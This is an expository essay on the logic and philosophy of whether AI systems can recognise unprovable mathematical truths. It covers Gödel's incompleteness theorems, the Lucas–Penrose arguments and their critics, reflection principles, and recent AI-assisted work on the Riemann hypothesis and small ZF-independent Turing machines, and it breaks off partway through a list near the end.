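# Can AI systems recognise mathematical truths they cannot prove?

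## Truth, proof and what "recognising" a truth would mean

A mathematical statement can be true without anyone being able to prove it, and people sometimes have good grounds for believing it anyway. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured, in effect, that the prime numbers thin out about as regularly as if they were placed at random. His own version, now called the Riemann hypothesis, concerned the zeros of the zeta function. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the passage in which Riemann calls his claim "very probable" and sets aside the search for a proof after some failed attempts. The proof arrived in November 2026, 167 years after he made the conjecture.

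Whether AI systems can do this too is an imprecise question, though logic removes much of the imprecision. "Prove" has an exact meaning only relative to a system of axioms, "cannot" has at least two meanings, and a machine that answers "true" may have reached that answer in several ways, some of them uninteresting.

### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, set up so that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a finite list of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement B in the list is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B".

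Two systems come up often, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA has a few axioms for adding one, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a program can easily tell whether a sentence is one of them. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics.

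Hardly anybody writes proofs this way. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article that strictly followed Hilbert's format. Even very rigorous prose leaves out much logical detail, as Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out in *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models. A published proof is closer to an argument that experts believe somebody could expand into a formal proof.

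Once somebody has expanded a proof into individual steps, a program can check that each one is an axiom or a correct application of a rule, without understanding the subject. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from end to end (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

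One way to find a proof is to generate every possible text in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that proves the statement. If a proof exists, this search will reach it, but the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, so the search is impractical for all but very short proofs. If no proof exists, the search runs forever, with no sign that it should stop.

A program can search mechanically for proofs in a formal system, but if the system proves only truths and contains basic arithmetic, no program can compute, for every statement, a length beyond which searching is pointless. Such a system proves "program P halts" exactly when P does halt, since a halting run is a finite calculation that the system can reproduce. If we could compute the cutoff, we could therefore decide, for any program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general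 procedure can tell from a program's code, in every case, whether it will stop or run forever (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

### Gödel's two theorems

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about what consistent formal systems cannot prove. The first, as later strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, is that for any consistent formal system S capable of a certain modest amount of arithmetic, there is a statement in the language of S that S neither proves nor refutes. Logicians call such a statement independent of S. The second theorem, which requires slightly more arithmetic, is that if S is consistent, it does not prove Con(S), the arithmetical sentence expressing that S is consistent.

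Some mathematical theories don't meet the hypotheses of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a system that proves or disproves every statement in its language, and so does elementary Euclidean geometry. The theorem does apply to PA and ZFC, and to any system formed by adding axioms to them, as long as the system stays consistent and a program can still recognise its axioms.

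Gödel's proof of the first theorem constructs the independent statement explicitly. It first gives every formula, and every list of formulas, a code number. Because proof-checking is mechanical, whether x is the code of a proof in S of the formula with code y is settled by a calculation on the two numbers, a calculation that can be carried out in S. So the language of S contains a formula meaning "the formula with code y has a proof in S".

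Next comes a general construction. Take any property of numbers that the language can express. Gödel's method yields a sentence that S proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. Feed in the property "codes a formula with no proof in S", and out comes a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of S, such that S proves:

G if and only if S has no proof of G.

People usually read G as "G is not provable in S". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this reading, since the construction guarantees only that G and that statement are either both true or both false, which is all the argument needs.

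Suppose S proved G. Some number would then code the proof, and a calculation within S would confirm this, so S would also prove "G has a proof in S". But S proves that G is equivalent to "G has no proof in S", so it would prove that too and contradict itself. Therefore, if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and since G holds exactly when S has no proof of G, G is true.

(Could S refute G instead? Not if S also avoids proving false claims that some number with a checkable property exists. Rosser found a variant of G in 1936 for which plain consistency is enough.)

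The second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning above is elementary enough to be formalised in S, so S proves "if Con(S), then G". A consistent S does not prove G, so it cannot prove Con(S) either.

Anyone who concludes that G is true has relied on S being consistent, which S itself does not prove. Adding Con(S) to S as an axiom makes G a theorem of the enlarged system, which has an unprovable Gödel sentence of its own. So Gödel's theorems don't exhibit truths that nobody could ever prove, since any statement that one system leaves open can be adopted as an axiom in another. Philosophers have nonetheless used the theorems to argue against mechanism, the view that minds are machines, as Detlefsen (1998) mentions in *Gödel's theorems*.

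### Statements that a single counterexample would refute

G is a Π1 statement (read "pi-one"), which means it has the form "every natural number passes some mechanical check". The standard example is "this program never halts", which means that for every n, the program is still running after n steps. Con(S) is also Π1, because it amounts to saying that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in S.

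Many famous conjectures have this form too. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has it on its face. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, describes a program by Adam Yedidia that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't look like a Π1 statement, but it is equivalent to one. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. A criterion due to Jeffrey Lagarias, which Washington and Yang (2020) discuss in *Analogues of the Robin-Lagarias Criteria for the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes the hypothesis equivalent to the claim that, for every n above 1,

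σ(n) < Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ).

For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so 12 passes, though not by much.

If a Π1 statement is false, it fails for some number, and a finite calculation can confirm the failure. Even very weak systems of arithmetic can reproduce that calculation, so they refute every false Π1 statement. No number of successful checks proves a true Π1 statement, and a given system may or may not have a proof of it.

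A Π1 statement independent of PA or ZFC must be true, because either system would refute it if it were false. Π1 statements are convenient for studying whether machines recognise truths, because a machine's judgement about one is always either right or wrong. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is not Π1. Its independence from ZFC leaves open whether it is true, or even whether it has a definite truth value.

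### Two meanings of "cannot prove"

In one sense, a machine cannot prove a statement because the statement is independent of the system in which the machine works. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records a compact example that Vladimir Reshetnikov found in October 2026, a Turing machine (a bare-bones model of a computer) with 215 states, which is very roughly a program of 215 instructions. It lists all proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it reaches a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF does not prove this. If ZF is sound, it does not prove that the machine halts either. Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference. The first explicit machine whose behaviour is independent of ZFC, presented in Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set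 Theory* (2016), had 7,910 states.

A program that accepts only ZF proofs would never find a proof that the 215-state machine runs forever, however much time or memory it had.

In the other sense, the statement is unproved within a budget. The formal system does prove it, but the machine has not found a proof with the time, memory and money it had. At the start of 2026, every AI system was in this position with the Riemann hypothesis. A proof that Lean would accept existed, in the sense that a winning line in a chess position exists before anyone sees it, but no AI system had produced it. It could have been shorter than the one Alpöge released. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days after that release, and that six checking programs accepted it after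 five hours.

Failure to find a proof within a budget is no direct evidence of independence, because an unsuccessful search looks the same whether the proof lies a little further on or does not exist. Attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed for a century and a half, although the axioms that Lean uses were strong enough all along. Independence can also be established without any failed search. We know from Gödel's theorem that ZF leaves the behaviour of the 215-state machine open.

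Both meanings require naming a system. BusyBeaverWiki cautions that a theorem in Rocq, another proof checker, need not be a theorem of ZF, because Rocq's logic is stronger. Lean's logic is also stronger than ZF. The Lean proof doesn't by itself establish whether the much weaker PA proves the Riemann hypothesis.

### Recognition without proof

With those distinctions in place, a machine recognises truths without proof if it meets three conditions:

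1. It gives a verdict on each statement, either "true" or "false" or a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1.
2. Its verdicts are reliable over a class of statements whose truth values nobody could guess from the base rate, the share of statements in the class that are true.
3. It cannot produce the proofs, in one of the two senses above, and whoever makes the claim has to specify which.

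The second condition matters most. Riemann gave a verdict without a proof, but a single correct verdict could be luck. Even many correct verdicts can be easy to produce. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026, and found that only 78 (21%) were counterexamples. Suppose, simplifying a good deal, that each counterexample refuted a conjecture and every other result confirmed one. A program that printed "true" 372 times would then have been right on 79% of the problems without reading any of them.

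Using credences doesn't solve this problem. They are usually tested for calibration, which means that about nine in ten of the statements given a credence of 0.9 should turn out true. A program that assigned 0.79 to every problem on that simplified list would be perfectly calibrated but would have recognised nothing, because recognition requires telling the true statements from the false ones.

The third condition requires a real attempt at a proof. If nobody asked the AI system for a proof, its failure to give one is little evidence that it can't. Scoring the answers also requires somebody to know which are right, usually from a proof or counterexample found by a person or a later AI system, or available in a stronger formal system. For the 215-state machine, the marker can use ZF plus Con(ZF) to check the answer. But an AI system that answers "it never halts" because it accepts Con(ZF)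 and reasons from it has a proof in that stronger system, so it fails the third condition relative to that system.

Suppose a language model does get good marks. Three duller explanations could account for them.

A model may call a statement true because it recalls what it has read. Asperti and colleagues describe how language models absorb much of the available mathematical prose during pretraining, when they learn to predict text. A model with training data from before November 2026 would have met many times the opinion that the Riemann hypothesis is probably true. If it called the hypothesis true, it would be repeating what mathematicians thought. A model may also have seen a statement's proof and kept only the conclusion. Evidence of recognition therefore has to come from new statements, or at least from statements for which the model has read neither the answer nor expert opinion.

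Another is a bias towards "true". Textbooks are full of theorems, and people mostly publish conjectures they believe. A model that leans towards "true" will do well on statements from such sources for the same reason as the program that prints one word. To rule this out, an experimenter can mix in false statements that look just as plausible and score the true and false ones separately.

The last explanation is a derivation that the model carried out but did not show. A model that works through a proof and prints only its conclusion has still proved the statement. The work might be in written reasoning that the developer keeps private. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's results came with even a compressed summary of the model's attempts. The derivation might also never be put into words. Asperti and colleagues allow that a model may implicitly encode the state of an argument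 in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, but they leave open whether this amounts to real tracking of a deduction. I expect this explanation to be the hardest to rule out.

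## Arguments from incompleteness that minds see what machines cannot prove

Gödel's theorem seems to show that a truth can be recognised without proof. S has no proof of G, yet people who follow Gödel's reasoning come to believe that G is true. Some philosophers and mathematicians have concluded that human minds can recognise truths in a way that no machine could. If they were right, logic alone would settle part of the question about AI systems.

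### Lucas's argument

J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, gave the version that most later writers discuss. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. With enough paper, somebody could write these down as rules and axioms, so the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
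2. A machine that models the mind has to be consistent and has to manage simple arithmetic.
3. So S has a Gödel sentence G. S does not prove G, and the machine therefore cannot produce G as true.
4. We can see that G is true.
5. So there is something a mind can do that this machine cannot. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first, by naming a definite machine. Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence as an axiom, but Lucas is right that the improved machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. He is also right that it doesn't help to build in a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences for ever, because the rule is finite and the machine that includes it still corresponds to a formal system.

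The argument works only if S is consistent and we know that it is. S doesn't have to be sound, although Lucas conflates soundness with consistency when he writes that a consistent system proves only truths. (If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".) His mistake doesn't affect the argument, because G is true if S is consistent.

Lucas also idealises minds and machines by giving both unlimited time. His argument is therefore about statements that have no proof in a given system, and has no bearing on theorems whose proofs a machine has not found within its computing budget. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports David Boyer's 1983 objection that everything a person ever says is finite, so a machine could store it. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a living person could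 still do, not with the record afterwards.

### What it takes to see that G is true

Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional "if S is consistent, then G is true", and S proves that conditional too, because it can reproduce the argument for the first incompleteness theorem. To do so, S has to prove that if it has a proof of G, then it also has a proof that such a proof exists. A program that lists the theorems of S will therefore eventually print "if Con(S), then G".

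S also proves the converse. An inconsistent system proves everything, including G, so if G has no proof, S must be consistent. S therefore proves that G and Con(S) are equivalent, and a person who affirms G when the machine does not adds only the belief that S is consistent.

Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. Lucas's argument requires much more, because he needs us to recognise the consistency of every consistent system that a mechanist might propose. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, tests this requirement with PA plus the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement, and PA refutes every false Π1 statement, so this system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. A proof of the hypothesis would show that the system is consistent, but we cannot tell by inspecting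 its axioms.

A defender of Lucas could say that an idealised mind would have settled the Riemann hypothesis anyway. Koellner anticipates this reply, noting that a mind that can tell whether any given system is consistent can decide every Π1 statement, which no program can do. Anyone who grants the mind this ability at the outset has already assumed that it can do something no machine can.

### Replies from Turing, Putnam and Benacerraf

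Turing had answered the argument before Lucas made it. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems show nothing about a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine that prints statements on good evidence, without proof, and is sometimes wrong, from printing G. The theorem limits what a machine can assert if its assertions are the theorems of a consistent formal system, and a fallible machine's assertions need not be.

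In his 1950 paper, Turing added that people often give wrong answers too, and that catching out a machine in this way is only a "petty triumph" over that one machine. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, replies that he is asking whether the mind differs from the machine, not which is better. He argues that a single difference, however trivial, shows that the mind is not that machine, and that he can find such a difference for any machine someone specifies.

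Lucas answers the point about error by saying that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back. He thinks an inconsistent machine would instead affirm both halves of the contradiction and every other statement too, since in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. But Turing had a much less crude machine in mind, and a program can also withdraw statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an inconsistency might lie so deep among someone's beliefs that they never draw any conclusion from it. A program could likewise contain an inconsistency from which it never derives anything.

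Lucas discusses a machine that can withdraw statements it has accepted, an idea he credits to the logician Hartley Rogers. The machine adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas makes one strong objection, which is that if the machine happens to try the negation of G before G, it will keep the negation for good, because adding the negation to a consistent S that does not prove G never produces a contradiction. Avoiding contradictions is therefore not enough to identify truths. He also objects that definite rules for adopting and dropping axioms would be another formal system, with its own Gödel sentence. This second objection is too strong, because a formal system never withdraws a theorem, and when a machine does withdraw statements, there may be no program that lists the ones it will end up keeping.

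The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the premise that we know S is consistent. He made the point in print in 1960, and to Lucas in conversation before 1961. If we are machines with formal system S, the second incompleteness theorem applies to us, and we cannot prove that S is consistent. We can prove only that if S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this too.

Lucas had two answers, both recorded in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that people can prove a system consistent from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic (PA). But Gentzen's proof relies on principles that go beyond PA, and someone could question their consistency too. It also isn't clear that mathematicians can step outside their own minds, as they can step outside PA, to prove themselves consistent. Lucas's second answer is that we must assume our own consistency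 to think at all. Perhaps we must, but that doesn't make the assumption true. And if the mind is a formal system S, it can prove its own consistency, Con(S), only if it is inconsistent.

Others applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, yet nobody infers that Lucas's mind is of a lower kind than other people's.

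Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) is probably the most influential criticism of Lucas's argument. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires a description of the system. The human mind might be a machine so complicated that no human can say which machine it is. If so, it would have a Gödel sentence like any other machine, but we could not write it down. On this view, Lucas has shown at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetic or nobody can understand the one that does.

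Lucas replied that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers. That deals with the smaller part of the problem, since working out the Gödel sentence from a list of the rules is routine and a computer can do it. But a computer's help doesn't give us the knowledge that the rules on the list are ours, or that they are consistent.

### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, revived the debate in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His first version assumes soundness and starts from mathematicians as a community:

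1. Suppose that mathematicians judge what is true by an algorithm, and that they could know the algorithm and know it to be sound.
2. The algorithm corresponds to a formal system, which has a Gödel sentence.
3. Since they know the algorithm to be sound, they know that this sentence is true.
4. The algorithm does not deliver the sentence. So mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm that they could know to be sound.

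This is valid, and Koellner shows that it is essentially a point Gödel made in 1951. To conclude that no machine matches the mind, Penrose must also rule out Benacerraf's possibility of an algorithm that is sound although nobody can know that it is. In his 1989 book he answered that mathematicians don't defer to obscure rules they could never understand, since they can reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious. But the steps of a proof can be obvious even if the brain process that produces them is too complicated for anyone to survey.

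*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a second argument, which most commentators overlooked. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought it much the more interesting of the two. It is meant to work even if nobody knows which machine they are. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to his critics, using "I am F" as shorthand for "the formal system F captures every unassailable method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use". Laid out in steps, it runs:

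1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My unassailable methods of proof are sound. So F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition that axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. So G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now shown, by unassailable reasoning, that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F captures all such reasoning, so F proves this conditional.
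6. But F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4. Therefore I am not F.

The "I" here is an idealised mathematician. Penrose counts only "unassailable" reasoning, meaning reasoning that is beyond correction, which lets him set aside ordinary slips and much of Turing's reply. His argument still requires that the idealised mathematician be entitled to trust those methods of reasoning.

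Chalmers located the fault in that self-trust. Stern (2018), in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, identifies it precisely. A statement is absolutely provable if the idealised mind can prove it by any means. Penrose's steps use the principles that everything absolutely provable is true and that whatever we have just proved is absolutely provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these principles together lead to a contradiction, though each sounds harmless on its own.

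Gödel's construction gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not absolutely provable". Suppose D were absolutely provable. Then D would be true, so D would not be absolutely provable. Hence D is not absolutely provable. But that conclusion is equivalent to D, so we have proved D, which means D is absolutely provable, and this is a contradiction.

Penrose derives a contradiction from "I am F" and concludes that "I am F" is false, but his other assumptions produce a contradiction without that claim or any other about machines. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro had already pointed out this inconsistency in 2003.

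Penrose has a reply to the charge of paradox. He restricts the idealised mathematician's official assertions to Π1 statements. As an illustration he describes a belief system that asserts a Π1 statement if and only if it is true. Such a system can, in its private musings, believe in its own soundness without any contradiction, because "I am sound" is not a Π1 statement and so never appears among its outputs. (It is not a computer program, since no program decides every Π1 statement.)

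The example is consistent, but it doesn't rescue the argument. In step 5, F has to prove "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". That conditional is about what humans can prove, so it is not a statement of arithmetic, let alone a Π1 statement. Stern finds that applying the two principles only to arithmetical statements removes the paradox, but Penrose can then no longer justify this step or the one concluding that F′ is sound. Sorting absolute provability into levels, so that each level applies only to statements about lower ones, doesn't help either, because the difficulty returns at every level. Stern cites Shapiro for this point.

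### Gödel's disjunction and what Koellner proved

Gödel himself had been more careful. In a lecture in 1951 he claimed only a disjunction: either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are questions about whole-number solutions of equations that no human proof could ever settle. He allowed that both might be true. His argument needs an idealised mind that proves only truths, but it doesn't require the mind to know anything about its own workings:

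1. Suppose that some formal system S proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove.
2. The mind proves only truths, so S is sound.
3. By the incompleteness theorem, some true arithmetical statement has no proof in S. Its negation has no proof in S either, because the negation is false.
4. What S cannot settle, the mind cannot settle. So that statement is absolutely undecidable.

Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no question is absolutely undecidable, but he didn't think he could prove either. In a remark that already contains Benacerraf's objection, he told the logician Hao Wang that if a computer did match human mathematical intuition, we would either not know its exact specification or not know that it works correctly.

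To find out what the incompleteness theorems support, Koellner formalises the debate in a system called EAT. It has the axioms of PA, the usual principles of truth, and strong principles for absolute provability. For example, the idealised mind proves every truth of logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants the mind such extravagant powers on purpose, because the more he concedes to Lucas, the more significant it is if Lucas's conclusion still doesn't follow.

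William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. He also proved that EAT refutes the claim that the mind can prove some particular machine to be its equal. Lucas and Penrose need the stronger claim that no machine is the mind's equal. EAT doesn't prove this, because Reinhardt showed that EAT is consistent with the statement that some machine matches the mind. Timothy Carlson later showed that EAT is even consistent with the mind being able to prove that some machine matches it. These principles therefore allow you to know that you are a machine, but not which one.

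EAT keeps truth on a leash. Its truth predicate applies only to sentences that don't themselves contain it, and Penrose's new argument requires more freedom than that. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore turns to a system called DTK, in which truth and absolute provability are "type-free", meaning that they can apply to sentences about truth and absolute provability. As Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain, DTK extends a theory of truth by Solomon Feferman that has a further predicate for "determinate" sentences, which contains the damage that paradoxical sentences would otherwise do. Koellner proves the following:

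- DTK proves Gödel's disjunction.
- DTK neither proves nor refutes that the mind surpasses every machine.
- DTK neither proves nor refutes that there are absolutely undecidable statements.
- Penrose's new argument is not valid in DTK.

The two independence results still hold if one strengthens the principles for absolute provability. Koellner also gives reasons to think that no plausible change in the theory of truth would alter them, though these fall short of a proof because nobody can survey every possible theory of truth. Gödel had hoped that a solution to the paradoxes would bring a clear proof that the mind is not a machine, but DTK, one respectable solution, does not provide one.

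Two steps of Penrose's argument remain in dispute. Koellner rejects them because they apply rules about truth and provability to sentences that are not determinate. In their earlier paper, *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), Corradini and Galvan defend both steps by interpreting the sentences over the formulas of arithmetic, but they find the argument partly inconclusive.

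Stern goes further than Koellner in one direction, describing reasonable-looking theories of truth in which one can prove that no machine that reasons by classical logic matches the mind. The proof uses the Liar sentence, which is equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Any classical system proves "the Liar or not the Liar", but in these theories that disjunction isn't true, because neither half is. A mind that proves only truths therefore doesn't prove it, and so differs from every classical machine. Because the mind differs here by proving less than the machine, the result doesn't support the superiority that Lucas claimed for the mind. Stern regards the argument as an artefact of a pathological feature of the theory.

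A more basic worry is that these theorems rely on a notion of what an idealised human could know, which Shapiro doubts is sharp and stable. Koellner grants the notion for the sake of argument but ends up sceptical of it too. Actual mathematicians forget things, make mistakes and die. If nobody can say which of these limits the idealisation should remove, then "the mind surpasses every machine" may have no definite truth value.

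### What follows for machines

Penrose still holds his view about computers, though his recent remarks concern understanding more than Gödel sentences. In an interview with Fink (2020), *Roger Penrose’s singular mind*, he said his big concern about AI was "that people will believe machines actually understand things". His example was a kind of symmetrical chess position that people recognise as a draw by thinking more abstractly, but that computers handle badly. According to TubeGraph's summary of a video interview, he suggested "artificial cleverness" as a better name for AI and compared it to mathematics students who repeat what they have learned without understanding it. In a 2024 conversation, posted in November 2026 as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he returned to his view that consciousness goes beyond any physics a computer could simulate.

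Fink took the chess example as a bad sign for the prospect of machines surprising us with original insights. The mathematics of 2026 has made that forecast outdated. It doesn't refute Penrose's own claim, because one can accept that an AI system produced a proof and still deny that it understood anything. De Toffoli and Duede make a similar distinction in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they argue that a real proof has to give people understanding. Recognition without proof, as defined by reliable verdicts, doesn't require understanding, since a system could sort true statements from false ones very well without understanding any of them.

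The arguments from incompleteness do not show that people are better than machines at recognising mathematical truths. A machine that works in PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom can derive G in the same way as a person who believes that PA is consistent, and neither derivation demonstrates a special faculty for seeing truth.

The failure of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments is not evidence that machines can recognise truths they cannot prove. It may be true both that a machine could match every human mathematician and that no existing AI system can tell true Π1 statements from false ones any better than its derivations allow. A language model that declares a Gödel sentence true is very likely repeating a textbook result from its training data. When a person or a machine affirms G, we still need to explain their judgement that Con(S) is true, and what could count as a good reason for accepting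 it.

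## Stronger axioms and very long proofs

A machine that works in S can add Con(S) as a new axiom, then do the same with each enlarged system. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman worked out how far this process can go. In principle it reaches every truth of arithmetic, but only if the machine makes the right choices along the way, and no program can make all of them.

### Reflection principles

Anyone who trusts S usually believes more than Con(S). They believe that whatever S proves is true. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses this, because arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for all its own sentences, but an infinite list of axioms comes close. For each statement P in the language of S, the list contains

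if S proves P, then P.

Logicians call this the local reflection principle for S. Con(S) is the case where P is "0 = 1". Under a stronger version, uniform reflection, if S proves of each number separately that it has some property, then every number has it.

Adding Con(S), the statement that S is consistent, to S is safe when S is sound. When S is merely consistent, adding Con(S) can make it inconsistent, even though Con(S) is true. For example, suppose S is PA with the false extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent, but Con(S) implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts the extra axiom.

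Starting from a sound formal system S, a machine can build S₁ = S + Con(S), then S₂ = S₁ + Con(S₁), and so on. It can collect the axioms from all these finite stages into one system, which logicians call stage ω. Stage ω is still a formal system that cannot prove its own consistency, so adding its consistency statement gives stage ω + 1. The stages continue through the ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past the finite.

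### Turing's ordinal logics and Feferman's theorem

Turing studied these sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) and called them ordinal logics. To get past infinitely many stages, a machine needs a program that lists the axioms collected so far. Many programs can produce the same list, and the choice of program affects what the next stage proves. Turing showed that for every true Π1 statement P, some choice of program gives a proof of P at stage ω + 1.

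That sounds like an escape from incompleteness, but his proof shows why it isn't one. Let P be Goldbach's conjecture. Write a program that lists the axioms of S, then Con(S), Con(S₁), Con(S₂) and so on, and that tests one more even number before printing each new axiom. If it ever finds a counterexample to P, it adds one further axiom, which states that the whole list is consistent. (Gödel's construction allows a program to refer to its own output in this way.) Call the listed system L. The next stage is L + Con(L), and there one can argue as follows:

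1. Suppose P has a counterexample. Then the program finds it, and Con(L) is one of the axioms of L.
2. So L proves its own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem L is inconsistent.
3. But L is consistent, by the axiom Con(L). So P has no counterexample.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never prints the extra axiom, and L is just stage ω described in an unusual way. If the conjecture is false, L is inconsistent, and the same three steps still derive P from Con(L). The derivation therefore gives someone a reason to believe P only if they already have a reason to accept Con(L), and the only way to be sure that L is consistent is to know that the program never finds a counterexample. Turing assigned to intuition the step in which a mathematician sees that a program describes a legitimate stage; the other steps are mechanical.

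Consistency statements are all Π1, and adding them is not enough to prove every truth of a more complex form. Feferman proved in 1962 that every true sentence of arithmetic can be proved by adding uniform reflection principles instead, in some sequence that continues far enough into the ordinals.

No program can choose the sequences. If a program could accept only legitimate sequences, and enough of them to prove every true Π1 statement, running it would produce a list of all true Π1 statements. A second program can list the false ones by searching for counterexamples. Every Π1 statement would eventually appear on one of the lists, so the two programs together would decide all of them, which no program can do. Choosing the right sequences of extensions is therefore at least as hard as deciding which Π1 statements are true.

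### Löb's theorem

The trust cannot come from S itself, because S can prove its own reflection principle only where the principle is useless. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S already proves P.

The proof follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P", and add "not P" to S as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that S has no proof of P. But S has no proof of P exactly when adding "not P" to S produces no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. This means "not P" contradicts the axioms of S, so S proves P.

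A program might accept a statement only when it has a proof in PA. If another program sends it a PA proof that *some* PA proof of P exists, but doesn't include that proof, the first program has no general rule for concluding P. If PA is sound, the missing proof exists and the program can search for it, but the search may be hopelessly long. With the reflection principle for PA as an extra axiom, it could accept P at once. Löb's theorem also prevents the program from endorsing a copy of itself merely because the copy uses the same axioms.

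The theorem limits only what S can prove, not what a program can output as an opinion or derive in a stronger system.

### A machine that halts only if ZFC is inconsistent

The smallest known Turing machine whose behaviour is independent of ZFC has 215 states and searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is consistent if and only if ZFC is. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the record stood at 748 states by the end of May 2016 and at 432 in August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026 it fell to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. The discoverers of the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and AI systems helped to formalise the last three.

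Part of the saving came from choosing a simpler theory to search. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, noted that the 230-state machine uses a surprisingly small theory that is consistent if and only if ZFC is. In November the same account shared news of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent (theHigherGeometer, 2026). New Foundations is weaker than ZFC in the relevant sense, and ZFC can prove that the machine never halts, so it doesn't break the record for ZFC. PA cannot prove that the machine never halts.

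Anyone who judges that the 215-state machine runs forever relies on two claims. The first is that the machine halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent, as its designers intended. Confirming this means checking a table of instructions, and there is a formal verification in Rocq. The claim was less secure for earlier machines. The original 7,910-state machine depends on a result by Harvey Friedman that, according to BusyBeaverWiki, has no known published proof.

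The second claim is that ZF is consistent, and here there are several kinds of ground:

- Running the machine gives almost none. The proofs it would reach in any feasible time are tiny compared with the ones mathematicians write.
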